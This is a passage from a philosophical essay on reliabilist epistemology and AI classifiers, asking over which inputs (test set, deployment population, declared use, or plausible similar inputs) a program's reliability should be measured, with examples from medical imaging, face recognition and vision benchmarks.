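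Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the puzzle to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. Suppose a model correctly answers most of the questions in a legal benchmark that supplies the texts needed for each one. One can describe this as success at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions from supplied texts, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the results, but they lead to different expectations when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help to choose between the descriptions.

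The same is true of the marker classifier's score at hospital A. Every test result there fits both "it recognises the disease" and "it recognises the disease in images from hospital A". The finite-sample guarantee supports only the second claim, because it covers only further images from the same source.

Goodman answered that we may project predicates that are well entrenched, meaning that people have often used them successfully in past predictions, as they have with "green" but not "grue". But entrenchment is a poor guide to which description of a classifier is accurate. "Recognises pneumonia in images from these two hospitals" sounds as contrived as "grue", but it may be the accurate description, rather than the more familiar "recognises pneumonia".

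Reynolds doesn't treat entrenchment as sufficient either. He argues that projectibility is a property of a particular inference from certain results to certain new cases, not of a benchmark. Evidence for such an inference can come from sampling the new cases, deliberately varying the features that might matter, background knowledge, or repeating the test with a different system, site or period. A larger random sample from the original source is none of these. So a test score can be excellent evidence about one class of inputs and almost none about another, and the score doesn't determine which class a reliabilist should care about.

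### Graham's normal circumstances

Many of these objections depend on the developer's freedom to choose the test distribution. A defender could answer them by finding something else that determines which inputs count. One candidate, from Peter Graham's version of reliabilism in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), is the history of the process.

In *Warrant, functions, history*, Graham starts from biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only pumping is their function, because its past benefits explain why animals have hearts. Graham defines normal conditions as the circumstances in which something acquired its function, together with relevantly similar ones. If a belief-forming process has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, justification depends on its reliability in normal conditions.

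This explains why a process can be good even though it fails in most of the universe. It also avoids using our world as the standard for everyone. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham discusses Goldman's example of imaginary beings who sense their surroundings by clairvoyance waves. Their beliefs seem justified even though clairvoyance doesn't work in our world. On Graham's theory they are justified, because clairvoyance is reliable in the conditions normal for those beings.

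Graham holds that functions can come from trial-and-error learning as well as from evolution. In such learning, an individual keeps a behaviour because it has worked. Training a classifier looks similar, since the learning procedure keeps adjustments that bring the outputs closer to the correct labels. The classifier would then have the function of labelling correctly, and its normal conditions would be those of the training data. Since the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, test accuracy would measure reliability in normal conditions. This is the best philosophical argument for judging reliability on the test distribution, because its reason for counting those inputs doesn't depend on how well the classifier does on them.

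The philosopher Stefan Buijsman accepts that Graham's theory probably covers classifiers, but doubts that anyone can say what their normal circumstances are. He objects to using the training data to define them because the people who collected it may have left out normal cases. Researchers found, for instance, that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Buijsman thinks it more accurate to say that the data failed to capture the normal world than that the classifier was built for a world without tape on its signs. A training set that contains only white men's faces doesn't correspond to any environment, whereas a young bird's perception developed in a real environment where it worked.

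Buijsman then considers the circumstances that the designers intended. This gives a better verdict on the stop signs, because the designers of a self-driving car certainly intend it to read them. But designers may intend a system to do far more than it can, or far less. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do many tasks that its designers probably hadn't planned for. Buijsman finds it implausible that people who used it for those tasks were unjustified merely because the designers hadn't intended that use.

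A defender can answer both objections. Graham's normal conditions include circumstances relevantly similar to the original ones, so a sign with tape on it may count as normal even if no training image shows one. The defender then needs an account of relevant similarity, and the test distribution no longer determines which conditions are normal. The defender can instead say that the taped sign is abnormal and that the belief is justified but false. Graham allows this, since he holds that the lowest grade of justification survives outside normal conditions as long as the process functions normally, while a higher grade also requires normal conditions. But the marker classifier came to label its training images correctly by following the marker, so it also functions normally when it follows the marker at hospital C. The doctor there would keep the lowest grade of justification while being wrong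 about 95% of the patients.

Graham notes that consciously designed functions differ from those that arise through feedback, because an invention can have a purpose it never fulfils. A defender can therefore set the designers' intentions aside. If people kept using GPT-3 for an unplanned task because it did the task well, that success could give it a new function. The first users are still a problem for this account, because it requires a function to have some history of success.

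Another reply is that the process that matters is the user's, not the program's. In work on testimony, Graham argues that a hearer's capacity to understand and filter what other people say has its own function of producing true beliefs. The argument may not extend to a program's outputs, but if it does, the classifier's training data don't define the relevant normal conditions.

Graham's remarks on implanted devices support the same conclusion. He holds that a device in someone's brain that was designed to detect the temperature doesn't justify the person's beliefs unless they acquired it in a way that gives it a function for them. By analogy, a classifier's training would not be enough to justify the beliefs a doctor forms by using it. The doctor would also need a history with the classifier, such as continuing to consult it because it has helped with diagnoses. The normal conditions would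 then be those of the hospital where it helped.

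## Does accuracy in the deployment population fix reliability?

If the relevant setting is the hospital where a program has helped, a reliabilist can set biological functions aside and measure reliability over the cases the program is used on. Alston's standard is similar, since it counts situations "of the sort we typically encounter". For a classifier, "we" are the people who use it and the situations are the inputs they give it. This gives the right verdict on the doctor at hospital C, where the marker classifier misclassifies 95% of patients. Developers also can't choose which cases count, as they could with test images, because they don't control who falls ill.

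Conee and Feldman doubted that "we" and "typically" are clear enough to settle anything. They asked, for example, whether seeing things during space travel would still be atypical if space travel became common. Both doubts matter more for programs than for eyesight, because one program can run in a hundred hospitals at once, each with its own patients and scanners, which change over the years.

### One program, several populations

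Suppose a company sells the marker classifier to hospitals A and B, and A supplies 90% of the images. The classifier's accuracy over all its customers' images is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

No doctor at either hospital has a success rate of 90.5%. If that figure determined justification, a doctor at B could have justified beliefs while doing no better than chance. Doctors at A could also lose their justification because of sales elsewhere. If the company signed up hospital C and all three hospitals sent equally many images, the overall accuracy would drop to 50%, even though nothing at A had changed.

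Counting each hospital separately is more sensible. *Beyond transparency*, by the philosopher Juan Durán, accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. Doctors can be wrong, so these comparisons don't measure how often the program was right, which is what a reliabilist needs to know. But they suggest that a single success rate for all the program's users would have been misleading.

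Accuracy can also vary among the people within one population, so a hospital is not a natural place to stop narrowing the population. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries. IBM's program was right about 87.9% of all the faces, 99.7% of the lighter-skinned men and 65.3% of the darker-skinned women. If its customers had sent it nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman, its accuracy would have been about 96%. Both the 96% and the 65.3% would then apply to a belief based on its output about a particular darker-skinned woman.

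When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM's program and from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft's. But an overall figure can still hide a group for which a program works badly. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* therefore counts separate results for relevant subgroups as part of the evidence for reliability. The paper doesn't offer a general test of which subgroups are relevant, and a critic could keep dividing the population until each group contained one photograph.

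Users also differ in what they conclude from the same output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, imagine a robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The program is equally accurate for both users, but their beliefs may be true at different rates. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability is relative to the person who forms the belief. If they are right, a description of the deployment population has to cover the users as well as the inputs.

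### Populations that change

Imagine that hospital A sees the same number of patients each month, half of them diseased. Until the end of June it sends its sickest patients to the scanner that prints the marker, and the classifier is 95% accurate. On 1 July a new manager starts assigning patients to scanners at random, and accuracy falls to 50%. The success rate since the start of January is 88.6% at the end of July, 80% at the end of September and 72.5% at the end of the year.

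Which of these figures applies to a belief that a doctor forms on 2 July? In *The Reliability Problem for Reliabilism* (2018), Matthew Frise raised this temporality problem for reliabilism in general. He argued that theories of reliability usually don't specify the period over which a process's performance counts, and that any plausible choice of period leads to implausible verdicts.

In the hospital example, if only past cases count, the doctor's belief on 2 July is as well justified as any she formed in June, although the program is now no more accurate than a coin toss. If future cases also count, the manager's decision lowers the justification of beliefs that doctors formed months earlier. If only present cases count, there may be just a handful of patients, or one, and the Single Case Problem returns.

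One solution is to treat reliability as a disposition, as Alston does, and ask how often the program would be right if it assessed many patients under the arrangements in force on 2 July. It would be right 50% of the time, so the doctor's belief is unjustified even though she doesn't know that anything has changed. Reliabilists can accept this, since their theory doesn't require believers to know how reliable their processes are. But we still have to specify whether "the arrangements in force" include only the scanner policy, or also the staff on duty, the winter's flu and the machine that was out of order that morning.

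Using a model can change the population it is used on. *Beyond transparency* discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The rating matched the records because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively and they had done well. If doctors had believed the model and given these patients ordinary care, more would probably have died, and the predictions would have started to fail. The model's success rate in use therefore depends partly on how many people believe it and what they do as a result.

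### Local and repeated validation

Validating a medical prediction model means testing it on patients whose records its developers didn't use to build it. In *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that such a test can show that a model worked well in a particular place and period, but not that it will work well elsewhere or later. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals, and both change over time.

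*External Validation of AI Models in Health Should Be Replaced with Recurring Local Validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends instead that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. Hospital B would learn from its first test that the marker classifier was useless there, and hospital A would learn the same from a repeat test after 1 July.

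Local tests are less precise because they rely on fewer patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy for 10,000 test cases, and within about 14 points for 100. A month's test on 100 patients would easily reveal a fall from 95% to 50%, but could miss a fall from 95% to 88%. A hospital can get a more precise estimate by pooling its results with those from other hospitals or earlier years, but this measures average accuracy across all those patients, which matters less to its doctors than accuracy on their current patients.

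Recurring validation is a good way to find out how accurate a program is at a particular place and time, but it doesn't explain why that accuracy rate, rather than another, determines whether a belief is justified. A hospital that tests every month probably chose that interval because a week brings too few patients and a year hides too much variation. Those reasons concern measurement, and they would change if the hospital doubled in size.

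### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the most developed reliabilist account of algorithms. Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. On their account, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. In Ferrario, Facchini and Durán's 2026 version, a person is justified in accepting an output as adequate for a task if and only if the process that produced it is reliable for that task.

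Because users can't inspect the program's steps, under this theory they rely on reliability indicators, signs that people have built, tested and used the program competently. Durán and Formanek began with four sources of reliability: methods for checking the code and comparing its results with observations, agreement between differently constructed models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán now sorts the indicators into three types. Technical indicators include accuracy, error handling and data quality. Scientific indicators concern how well the program's categories and assumptions fit established knowledge in the field. Social indicators concern whether other experts have debated, replicated and accepted the results. For a pneumonia classifier, a hospital might ask how accurate it was elsewhere, whether its labels match what doctors mean by pneumonia, and whether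 independent radiologists have had a chance to criticise it.

Durán holds that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that the weight of each indicator varies with context. Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also want researchers to have reasons to think their checking methods are reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

The theory doesn't make entirely clear whether the indicators are evidence of reliability or part of reliability itself. Durán's main example of a bad classifier illustrates the difference. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network to label photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954 on about 1,850 photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable because its categories have no connection with what psychologists and social scientists know about crime.

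Someone who only counts true beliefs could reach the same verdict by pointing out that the score came from one collection. Durán also wonders, in a footnote, whether the score would hold up on a larger and more varied one. But if the network did equally well on every population of faces that anyone tried, it would be reliable by that count. Anyone who still called it unreliable would be judging beliefs by something other than how often the process behind them produces true ones. Conee and Feldman's third condition, that a rule must stay true to reliabilism, excludes any such standard.

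The indicators therefore fit reliabilism best as evidence of a high success rate over some range of cases, and the 2026 paper does describe them as evidence that later findings can overturn. Neither Alston's "appropriate range", which Durán adopts, nor the 2026 paper's appeal to the cases in which people use the process settles whether hospital B's patients count when we assess the process's reliability for a doctor at hospital A. The paper's indicators include tests at outside sites, monitoring after deployment and rules for handling updates, all of which would help a hospital notice that the classifier's accuracy there differed from the published figure. But the hospital would first have to decide which sites and which period it cared about.

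Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three difficulties for the theory. First, it has to explain how the properties that make a process count as reliable give any warrant to beliefs in its results. Second, an artefact's internal features are essential to its reliability, but computational reliabilism assesses reliability mainly by external signs. Third, the theory has to deal with opacity about errors.

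The last two bear directly on the choice of population. At hospital A before July, the marker classifier could have had clean code, an excellent record, a respected team and satisfied radiologists. The manager could not have learned from any of this that the way patients were assigned to scanners mattered, whereas a new brand of X-ray film viewer did not. Someone who knew about the marker could have predicted the accuracy at all three hospitals from their scanner policies. Schmidt and Blatt, who follow Alvarado here, conclude that users or their advisers need some basic information about how a program works to foresee its errors. External indicators are therefore a weak guide to how far a success rate will carry over from one population to another, though this doesn't refute the claim that reliability is a success rate in use.

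### Rare but serious errors

Another objection is that a high success rate in the deployment population is not enough for reliability. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argued in a 2020 lecture that a single error can be bad enough to make a program unreliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. Suppose that a program matches faces from crime scenes with photographs of suspects and makes one mistake in 10,000 cases, a success rate of 99.99%. If the mistake places an innocent person at the scene of a murder, Humphreys thinks we should stop treating the program as a source of knowledge.

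Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. A random error, such as a one-off hardware fault, is bad luck and needn't count against the program. One can tell the two apart by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test works for passing faults but is of little use for classifiers, which normally give the same output for the same image. Nearly all their mistakes would recur, including ones that affect a single odd photograph.

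For systematic errors, Durán offers several remedies, depending on what went wrong with the indicators:

- An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. A face recognition program that works on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Durán would suspend judgment about its reliability until the masks come off or engineers adapt the program.
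- An indicator may be mistaken, as with the supposed signs of criminality in faces. Users should then give it up once a better one is available.
- An indicator may be missing altogether. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Durán relies here on doctors and researchers to question such outputs, and lets their judgment override the other indicators.

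The first remedy amounts to changing the reference class. A border guard in 2020 saw mostly masked faces, so the program may have been unreliable in that deployment population. Durán still judges the program reliable, but only for bare faces. This restriction is reasonable because guards can see a mask and know when to distrust the output. Nobody at hospital A, however, could have known to watch for the manager's new policy.

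Durán argues similarly about BenevolentAI, a program that helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug can leave people with weakened immune systems more exposed to other viruses, but Durán thinks the program remains reliable for everyone else. However, any program can keep a perfect record if users may exclude every group it fails. This exclusion is justified because there was an independent reason for it. Researchers knew that the drug suppresses part of the body's antiviral response, so they could have identified the group at risk before any patient was harmed.

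One of Durán's illustrations of Humphreys's worry is the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software, taken over from Ariane 4, had tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number. Durán treats the failure as statistically insignificant because the software had worked on every earlier occasion. But those occasions included the flights of Ariane 4, which never reached such velocities. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the software would have failed every time. If the relevant population is flights on that trajectory, a reliabilist can judge the software unreliable without a special rule for serious errors.

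That approach cannot handle the face-matching example, because the mistake there really is rare in the population that matters. Schmidt and Blatt suggest that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes, but a program that makes one error in 10,000 cases would meet almost any threshold short of perfection. Their suggestion to treat false alarms separately from missed cases is more promising. If the program declares a match in only 20 of the 10,000 cases and one of those is the mistake, a belief based on a declared match is true 95% of the time. That may well be too low for a belief that could send someone to prison. Humphreys's objection is then, at least in part, an objection to judging every belief by the program's overall accuracy.

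### Heller's contextualism

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one population that is always the right one. Mark Heller made a similar argument about process types in *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality* (1995). He pointed out that people use the word "reliable" without difficulty, even though anything they apply it to belongs to many types with different success rates. Listeners can tell from context which type the speaker means. Heller therefore thought it unreasonable to demand a general principle that selects the type in every case.

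This has obvious appeal when applied to populations. When the head of radiology at hospital A asks whether the marker classifier is reliable, she means on A's patients, and the answer before July is yes. A health minister who asks the same question means across the country, and the answer may be no. The two answers are compatible, just as a person can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

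Conee and Feldman agree that "reliable" is sensitive to context in one respect, since people demand more reliability when more depends on it. They deny that context usually picks out a type of process, but they give an example where it does. A man explains that he has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill and putting it in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. He adds that only the first two usually work. He then jump-starts the car and says that the process he just used is reliable. Everyone knows which type of process he means, because he has listed the candidates and what he did falls under only one of them.

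Ordinary talk about what people know is seldom like this. When someone in the room with Smith says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, nobody has listed any ways of forming beliefs. The speaker might be thinking of seeing familiar objects at a reasonable distance, of seeing well-lit trees, or of no way of forming beliefs at all. The remark is still true, and its truth doesn't seem to depend on what the speaker had in mind.

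The speaker can also have the wrong process in mind. In another of their examples, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a very brief glimpse in poor light, and says her belief is unjustified. But Smith recognised the bird by its song, which Jones hadn't thought of, and she does know what it is. Whether her belief is justified depends on how she identified the bird, not on how Jones thought she did.

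Clever Hans cases involve the opposite mistake. The head of radiology assumes that the program finds signs of disease in the lungs, so she calls its outputs well founded. That process would be reliable, but the program is actually detecting a marker in the corner of the image. If the speaker's assumptions fixed the relevant process type, the belief would be justified by the reliability of a process that never took place.

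Heller's appeal to context works better for populations than for types. The head of radiology may be wrong about how the program works, but she probably knows which hospital she is asking about. Context can therefore settle which population she means, but not which population determines whether a particular doctor's belief is justified. A minister and a head of radiology could discuss the same belief, and one could call it unjustified while the other called it justified. Heller could accept that both speak truly, but a doctor deciding whether to believe the output would still want to know which of them to listen to.

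### Can a declared use fix the class?

The old-car case includes the concession that context can fix the type when somebody has listed the candidates. Regulators require manufacturers to do something similar. The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Engineers already had a similar idea, since a standard definition of validation, which Durán and Formanek quote, is relative to "the intended uses of the model".

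In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an early example, IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its declared use was to detect disease beyond the mild stage in adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, in photographs taken with one model of camera. This declaration is public, and the manufacturer had to settle on it before doctors began to rely on the program, so nobody could adjust it to suit the verdict on a particular belief. By Conee and Feldman's standards, it is a principled way of drawing a line.

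However, the declared use specifies only which cases count, and a success rate also depends on how common each kind of case is. In the trial behind the authorisation, IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of the patients who had the disease and about 90% of those who did not. If these figures hold in two clinics that both follow the declared use, the reliability of a belief based on a positive result can still differ between them. In a clinic where 20% of the patients have the disease, such a belief is true about 69% of the time. In a clinic where 5% have it, such a belief is true about 31% of the time.

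The range can be far wider when a classifier uses a shortcut. "Chest X-rays of adult hospital patients" would be an ordinary declaration for the marker classifier, and it covers hospitals A, B and C. Accuracy in that population could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on which hospitals use the program and how much. The manufacturer could narrow this range by declaring that the program is only for hospitals that send their sickest patients to the scanner with the marker. But it would have to know about the shortcut to declare this, and it would then do better to remove the shortcut.

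Even if manufacturers did declare the exact mix of cases they had in mind, justification would then depend on what they declared. Suppose two companies sold identical programs to hospital A, one declared for hospitals like A and the other for a national population in which the accuracy is 60%. A doctor's justification would again depend on which company had supplied the program. The second company could remove the difference by issuing a new leaflet, without changing the program.

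Documents can also matter in more ordinary ways, by informing people about a success rate or by changing it, and neither requires the documents to define which cases count. A doctor who reads in a leaflet that a program is for adults won't use it on children, which changes the beliefs she forms and may raise her success rate. The leaflet can also give her a reason to trust the output. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users can't assess a program themselves and have to rely on certifiers, independent bodies that check programs against accepted standards. Certifiers need a description of the program's main parts, the design choices behind it and the problems its developers foresee. One of Schmidt and Blatt's examples is a police robot whose map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so officers need to learn in training that it may miss something in a contaminated laboratory. The documents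 and the training help people to act responsibly, and they may make the officers' beliefs more reliable.

Uses outside the declaration show the same thing. Suppose a doctor uses a program declared for adults on a seventeen-year-old patient, and the program works just as well at that age. She may be breaking a rule and, without other evidence, taking an irresponsible risk. But the output is as likely to be true as it would be for an eighteen-year-old. A reliabilist who called her belief unjustified would need a reason other than the patient's age, and would most naturally look for one in the program's accuracy on similar patients.

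## Should reliability cover all plausible inputs, or only similar ones?

A program's accuracy on patients who resemble a particular seventeen-year-old doesn't depend on how many such patients visit the hospital. This suggests that reliability should cover inputs that could occur, even if no one gives them to the program. A manufacturer can't change this range of inputs by issuing a leaflet or signing up new customers. But a great many inputs could occur, and a reliabilist has to decide how many to count.

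### All possible inputs

The widest range covers every input the program could accept, which includes enough static to make any tree classifier fail. Even for grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has 1,889 digits.

Leaving out the static doesn't help if we also leave open which labels are correct. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning that David Wolpert proved in a general form in 1996. Suppose a classifier has to label three new photographs "maple" or "oak", and we assume nothing about which trees they show. The correct labels could fall in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Whatever the classifier outputs, it gets all three right under one of these labelings, two right under three of them, one right under three, and none right under one. Its average accuracy is therefore

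(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (8 × 3) = 12/24 = 50%.

The same holds for any number of new photographs, because exactly half of the possible labelings match the classifier's output for each one. The best tree classifier averages 50% accuracy, and so does a program that always outputs "maple". More training data doesn't change this, because for every labeling of the new photographs that continues a pattern in the old ones, there is another that breaks it.

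This calculation varies the correct labels of the photographs, so the average includes worlds in which trees that look exactly like maples are oaks. If a reliabilist gave all these worlds equal weight, every method of telling two things apart, including human eyesight, would be trivially unreliable, because none could beat a coin toss. The theorem doesn't rule out learning in our world, where trees that look alike are usually the same species. But it means that one method can be more reliable than another only if some labelings are given more weight than others.

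### Unusual views of ordinary objects

The range of plausible inputs excludes both the static and the worlds where oaks look like maples. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that image classifiers are unreliable even over this range. His evidence includes an experiment on strange views of familiar objects.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, an image classifier that was right about 77% of the photographs in ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories. They showed it images of detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic. When the objects were upright, at angles and distances common in photographs, the classifier was right 83% of the time. When positions and rotations were chosen at random, so that an object might be tilted, upside down, very close or far away, it was right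 only 3.09% of the time for the median object. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow and an overturned fire truck a bobsled. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a right answer into a wrong one. Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs also got more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified wrong.

Buijsman adds examples from other studies, in which a classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana and a mushroom on some wood as a nail. He also mentions fraud detection programs that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. This was a useful sign of fraud before the COVID-19 pandemic, but stopped being one when people's shopping habits changed.

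The 97% error rate in the pose experiment counts every pose as equally likely, however. School buses are seldom upside down in mid-air. If a share *s* of the views are random poses and the rest are usual ones, the accuracy is roughly

(1 − *s*) × 83% + *s* × 3%,

which is 82% when *s* is 1% and 43% when *s* is 50%. If we set *s* by how often such views occur in use, we are back to the deployment population. If we count every pose equally, the figure depends on how far the poses extend. The classifier's successes were mostly with objects near the camera, so Alcorn and colleagues would probably have measured a higher accuracy if they had left out the distant ones.

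Engineers face the same choice when they test whether a model is robust. Grote and colleagues describe one definition on which a robust model's performance stays fairly stable under changes that one can reasonably expect in the context, and the acceptable drop in performance depends on how serious errors would be. But people expect different things. A radiologist who has only worked at hospital A may find it odd to see the marker on a healthy patient's X-ray, while a colleague from hospital C would expect it.

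Goldman had faced this difficulty in 1986, when he proposed judging processes by their reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds with the general features we believe ours has. Graham recounts that Goldman dropped the proposal two years later, partly because it was unclear which beliefs should count, and whose. Pollock and Cruz added that the beliefs might be unjustified or wild, so if we believed in wizards, normal worlds could contain them.

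### How current models do

The pose experiment tested the classifiers of 2018, and later studies of newer models on other kinds of unusual input have had mixed results. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025), models that describe images in words did well on common objects but substantially worse on 3D-printed copies with different colours and textures. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measures how accurately vision models pick out the objects in a scene from new viewpoints. Some models became much worse at extreme viewpoints, and the strongest model, DINOv3, was among the worst there for coat racks and guitar stands.

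The most useful recent figures for a reliabilist compare language models' single answers with their consistency across close variants of a question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout.

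On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception questions than with questions about text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model in a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores would probably be higher on easy questions in general.

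The single-try score is closer to reliability in Goldman's sense because it is the share of outputs that are true. The consistency score is stricter, since one wrong answer makes the whole family count as a failure. A model that was right 97% of the time on each of four questions, with independent errors, would get all four right only 88.5% of the time. Still, users can learn from the consistency score, but not from the single-try score, that in some families the model's answers change from right to wrong when the question changes slightly. There is less reason to call a belief about a question in such a family reliable.

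On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder visual test, eight recent models all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three runs. Even after GPT-6-Astra was added, the best score was only 45.3% for recognising text and 50.0% for visual reasoning. GPT-6-Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on perceiving colour. A model can therefore be reliable over one broad range of plausible images and unreliable over another.

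### Athena and Fortuna

Counting fewer situations would raise these success rates, but Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, count more. They hold that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable across a wide range of possible environments, including ones that differ greatly from ours but are compatible with experiences like ours.

Two of their characters, whom Buijsman discusses at length, show why a narrower range might be a mistake. Athena and Fortuna are travelling through a district full of barn façades, which look like barns from the road but have nothing behind them. By coincidence, all the real barns there are yellow, and no other building is. Athena has long experience of barns but mistakes the façades for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now believes that every yellow building is a barn.

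Suppose the district has 20 barns and 80 façades. Athena believes that all 100 are barns and is right 20% of the time, while Fortuna identifies the barns perfectly. Yet Athena's beliefs seem justified and Fortuna's don't. Henderson and Horgan explain this by how the two methods perform outside the district. Athena's works in most places where barns look like barns, while Fortuna's fails wherever barns come in other colours.

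Fortuna closely resembles the marker classifier at hospital A, with yellow paint as her shortcut. But she learned from a single example, whereas a training set may contain thousands.

A wide range also fits the idea that good perceivers are alert to risk. In *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, Henderson and Horgan (2013) describe how training makes a person or an animal respond automatically to information about the risks it has met. This responsiveness makes perception more reliable, and they count it as part of the perceiver's competence. The marker classifier lacks this responsiveness. It outputs "diseased" just as readily at hospital C as at hospital A, so any caution has to come from the doctor who reads the output.

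Graham replies that wide reliability is too much to ask of perception. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works in their habitat but would fail in many other possible environments. He thinks this kind of perception can still justify beliefs. On his view, Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified because her method is reliable only by luck, while Athena's are justified because her method is reliable in normal conditions, and not by accident. Graham says Henderson and Horgan confuse being reliable only locally with being reliable by accident, since the birds' method is reliable only in their habitat but not by accident.

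The birds are a good counterexample to the requirement of wide reliability, at least for anyone who grants that birds can have justified beliefs. The requirement also faces a measurement problem. According to Graham, Henderson and Horgan deny that we can say what counts as "most" possible environments, since there are infinitely many and we have no way to measure their volume. Without such a measure, we can't calculate a success rate across a wide range of environments.

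### Buijsman's argument for a smaller range

Buijsman uses AI systems to argue that reliabilists should count fewer cases, for human perception as well as for programs. He imagines a user who can't see an image and simply believes what a program outputs about it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such a user can sometimes have a justified belief.
2. According to reliabilism, the belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable.
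3. The program is unreliable over all possible inputs, and even over all plausible ones.
4. The relevant process type is broad, roughly "believing what this program outputs".
5. So reliability must depend on a smaller set of cases than all those that fall under the type.

Buijsman supports the first premise by pointing out that self-driving cars use vision models like those in the pose experiment and do rather well on highways. Even a simple model can predict house prices better than people can if the houses are of the kinds it was trained on. He defends the fourth premise by surveying published rules for choosing process types, most of which give no reason to split the type by the program's input. He extends the conclusion to other processes because he sees no fundamental difference between believing a program and other ways of forming beliefs.

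Newer models weaken the third premise as a claim about AI systems in general, but the argument needs only some programs that, like the marker classifier, work well on a substantial set of inputs and badly on the rest. The first premise is harder to defend for such a program. Both sides agree that the classifier's outputs at hospital A are usually true, but they disagree about whether a doctor who doesn't know about the marker is justified in believing them, so we can't use this program to support the argument without assuming the answer.

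The conclusion is also limited, because it excludes only the widest ranges of inputs. The deployment population, meaning the inputs for which people actually use these systems, is a smaller range too, and Buijsman himself appeals to it. He prefers similarity because of the face-labelling programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, which did far better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. If we count the whole deployment population, beliefs about both groups get the same success rate. If we count only faces similar to the one in the photograph, a belief about a lighter-skinned man comes from a reliable process, and a belief about a darker-skinned woman probably doesn't.

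### Similar content and similar input

Buijsman proposes restricting the range to cases that involve beliefs with similar content and inputs sufficiently similar to the actual one. He also requires that the process's success over this range not be accidental.

The restriction on content is there because a program can be good at recognising some things and bad at others. Buijsman cites research in which image classifiers did well on teapots, cats and hammers but badly on screens and printers. For a belief that a picture shows a hammer, he would count the cases in which the program outputs "hammer" and those in which it should have but didn't.

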